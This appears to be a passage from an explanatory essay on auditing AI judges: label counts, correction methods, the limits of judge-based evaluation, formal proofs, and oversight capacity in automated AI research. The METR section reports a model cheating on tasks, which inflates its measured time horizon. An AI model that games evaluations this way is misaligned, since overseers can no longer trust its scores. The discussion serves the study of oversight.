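Suppose the policy is wrong 20% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of its wrong answers. A sample of 100 labeled answers contains about 20 wrong ones, so the estimated false positive rate has a standard error of about nine points, and the developer couldn't reliably tell a rate of 20% from one of 35%. Reducing the standard error to three points takes about 180 wrong answers, or about 900 labels. If the policy improves until only 5% of its answers are wrong, the same precision takes about 3,600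 labels.

The developer can also use the labels to correct the judge's scores. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the judge grades a large number of answers, and experts grade a few of the same kind. The corrected score is

judge's average on the large set + (experts' average − judge's average) on the small set.

If the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers, and on 200 others it accepts 72% while the experts accept 60%, the corrected score is 70 − 12 = 58%. The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it imprecise. At best, the judge's verdicts make each expert label worth

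1 / (1 − MCC²)

labels, where the MCC is the judge's on this policy's answers.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half if its verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's answers are correct. Under that condition, the square of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the verdicts and the truth can't exceed 0.5, so each label used with the judge is worth at most two used without it. The proof covers accept-or-reject verdicts and every correction method that is right on average, provided the method treats the judge as a black box and samples answers uniformly.

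Typical savings are smaller. If a policy is right 80% of the time, and its judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time, but the MCC is only 0.42. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs about 820 with it. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random agrees with the truth on 82% of them and gives the right average score, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

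The paper extends the limit to judges that make fewer mistakes than the policy, which shows how the effort an audit takes changes as a policy catches up with its judge.

| Judge's mistakes, compared with the policy's | Most that one expert label can be worth | Labels the developer still needs, instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 20 | 50 |
| A quarter as many | 8 | 125 |
| Half as many | 4 | 250 |
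| As many | 2 | 500 |

These are best cases. In tests on two benchmarks, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* found that yes-or-no verdicts never more than doubled the value of each label, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Developers can do better when judging is much easier than the task, or when they have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The paper also found that dividing the answers into groups and correcting each group separately rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary sampling from the same groups.

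Skipping the labels is risky even with a judge that is usually right. If a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, its score for a model can be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it would rank two models in the wrong order even though their true scores are almost 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, a developer would need a judge with more than 99% agreement for every model to be sure of ranking them correctly.

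Some researchers accept a slightly biased estimate in exchange for a more precise one. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate along with two rates for the judge, the share of failures it flags and the share of good outputs it flags by mistake. They use the expert labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's rates, and the estimated rate must stay within that range. If the judge flags 16 of 20 known failures, the range for the first rate is about 67% to 87%. If it flags 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%.

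This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best earlier methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A developer would need roughly 10% and 40% more labels, respectively, to get the same improvements. In both main tests, however, the judge was much larger than the model it graded. Shen and colleagues, for example, used a 70-billion-parameter judge to estimate the failure rate of a 7-billion-parameter model. The tests therefore don't show how the method performs when the judge is weaker than the model it grades.

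The method also depends on having the right ranges. Shen and colleagues prove that if the error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, collecting more data never removes the bias. When failures are rare, the rate of false alarms matters most. If a model fails 5% of the time, a one-point mistake about how often the judge flags good outputs distorts the estimate 19 times as much as a one-point mistake about how often it flags failures.

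A developer who reuses error rates from an older policy could easily miss that a judge has fallen behind. Suppose the judge flagged 80% of the old policy's failures and 5% of its good outputs. The developer estimates the failure rate as (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05). The new policy fails 20% of the time, but its failures are subtler and the judge flags only 45% of them. The judge still flags 5% of good outputs, so it flags 13% of all outputs, and the formula gives a failure rate of 10.7%, about half the true rate. Shen and colleagues avoid this by re-estimating the error rates for each model they test, but they also suggest transferring error rates between tasks in future to reduce the number of labels needed. That would be safe only if someone checked that the rates still held.

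### Checks that need no judge

A proof checker avoids these problems because it verifies a proof instead of estimating whether it is right. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. For those, readers have to rely on human mathematicians or on judges like those that missed many of the errors in *Hard2Verify*.

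Developers can use the formally proved manuscripts to measure how often a judge rejects right results, but not how often it accepts wrong ones, because a Lean proof shows only that a result is right. A failed attempt to write a Lean proof doesn't show that the result is wrong, since the proof may just be hard to formalise. Developers would also need manuscripts with known errors to measure the false positive rate before trusting the judge on the rest. The proved results may also be a biased sample, since some areas of mathematics are presumably easier to formalise than others.

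A formal proof can also establish something other than what the manuscript claims. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or a model has to write that statement. If the statement accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd, every conclusion follows and Lean will accept the proof. A mathematician still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

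Some grading decisions can't be left to a program. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it had already warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

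METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and a small change in the success rate can move it a long way if success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the success rate falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles. If a judge missed cheating on a fifth of all attempts and counted them as successes, the horizon would grow by four doublings, a factor of 16. Readers can see METR's range only because METR found the cheating and published more than one score.

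### Who does the auditing

Every check that can reveal a judge's shared or hidden errors needs experts, except for formal proofs and other automatic tests. *Hard2Verify* used experts who needed at least two and a half hours per proof on average. At that pace, the 900 labels in the earlier example would take one mathematician more than a year of full-time work. Those labels would measure one judge's false positive rate on one policy's answers, and the developer would have to repeat the work after further training.

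Audits are also hard to repeat exactly. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to grade models' answers to European executives' decision tasks, warns that extending the benchmark to newer models becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A new panel would give different scores, which the researchers would have to cross-check statistically. If the new panel were more lenient, a newer policy would appear to have improved and its judge would look harsher, even if neither had changed.

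*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this shortage in AI research and development. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Oversight capacity is the ability to oversee, including people's expertise and time and monitoring tools. An organisation may have this capacity and still not use it, because of cost or negligence.

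Automation could narrow the gap. If models write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time to check the results. Models also leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor models continuously, which would be unacceptable for human employees. Better models may make fewer errors.

Automating AI research could widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight people can provide. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Automated researchers also produce more work to review, and their errors may be harder to notice. Chan and colleagues don't estimate whether automation will widen or narrow the gap overall, but they propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track to find out.

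If a model produces twice as much work and makes half as many errors per page, the total number of errors is unchanged, but reviewers have to read twice as many pages to find them. Developers could have a judge choose which pages people read, but they would have to give reviewers some pages at random as well. A judge that has fallen behind won't choose the pages with the errors it misses, so reviewers who see only its choices will find little wrong.

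Companies could address this problem directly by reviewing how well their oversight had worked, including the defects that people later found in AI-generated work. Chan and colleagues recommend this review and expect it to take companies the most effort of their proposed measures for tracking oversight.
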